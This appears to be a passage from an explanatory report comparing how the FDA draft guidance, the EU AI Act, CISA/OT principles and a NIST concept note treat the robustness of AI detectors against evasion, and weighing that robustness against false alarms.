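The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Since 2023, federal law has required manufacturers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the device's software components. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA listed model evasion among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is a recommendation, and the draft set no minimum level of resistance to evasion. The agency may have changed its advice since then.

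### Which requirement gives way?

| Text | Binding on suppliers or operators? | Mentions evasion? | Sets a measurable test of resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No, but suppliers must publish the levels they tested |
| OT principles | No | Yes, briefly | No |
| NIST concept note | No | Yes | No, but it promises measurable steps |
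| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | No | Yes | No |

The AI Act requires robustness as well as transparency and human oversight, so a supplier cannot excuse an easily fooled detector by pointing to its clear instructions. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and degree of transparency, and oversight that suits the risk. If the toy detector were high-risk, its supplier could argue that either the version that resists padding or the one that raises fewer false alarms is appropriate.

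CISA and its partners come closer to setting a priority, because they put physical safety first and tell operators to stop relying on an AI system that performs badly. This guidance helps an operator decide when to stop using a detector, but not how many false alarms to accept in return for better resistance to evasion.

EU law presumes that a supplier who follows an officially recognised European technical standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The people who write the standard for Article 15 could therefore eventually decide, in practice, which attacks a detector has to withstand and how much accuracy it may lose in the process.
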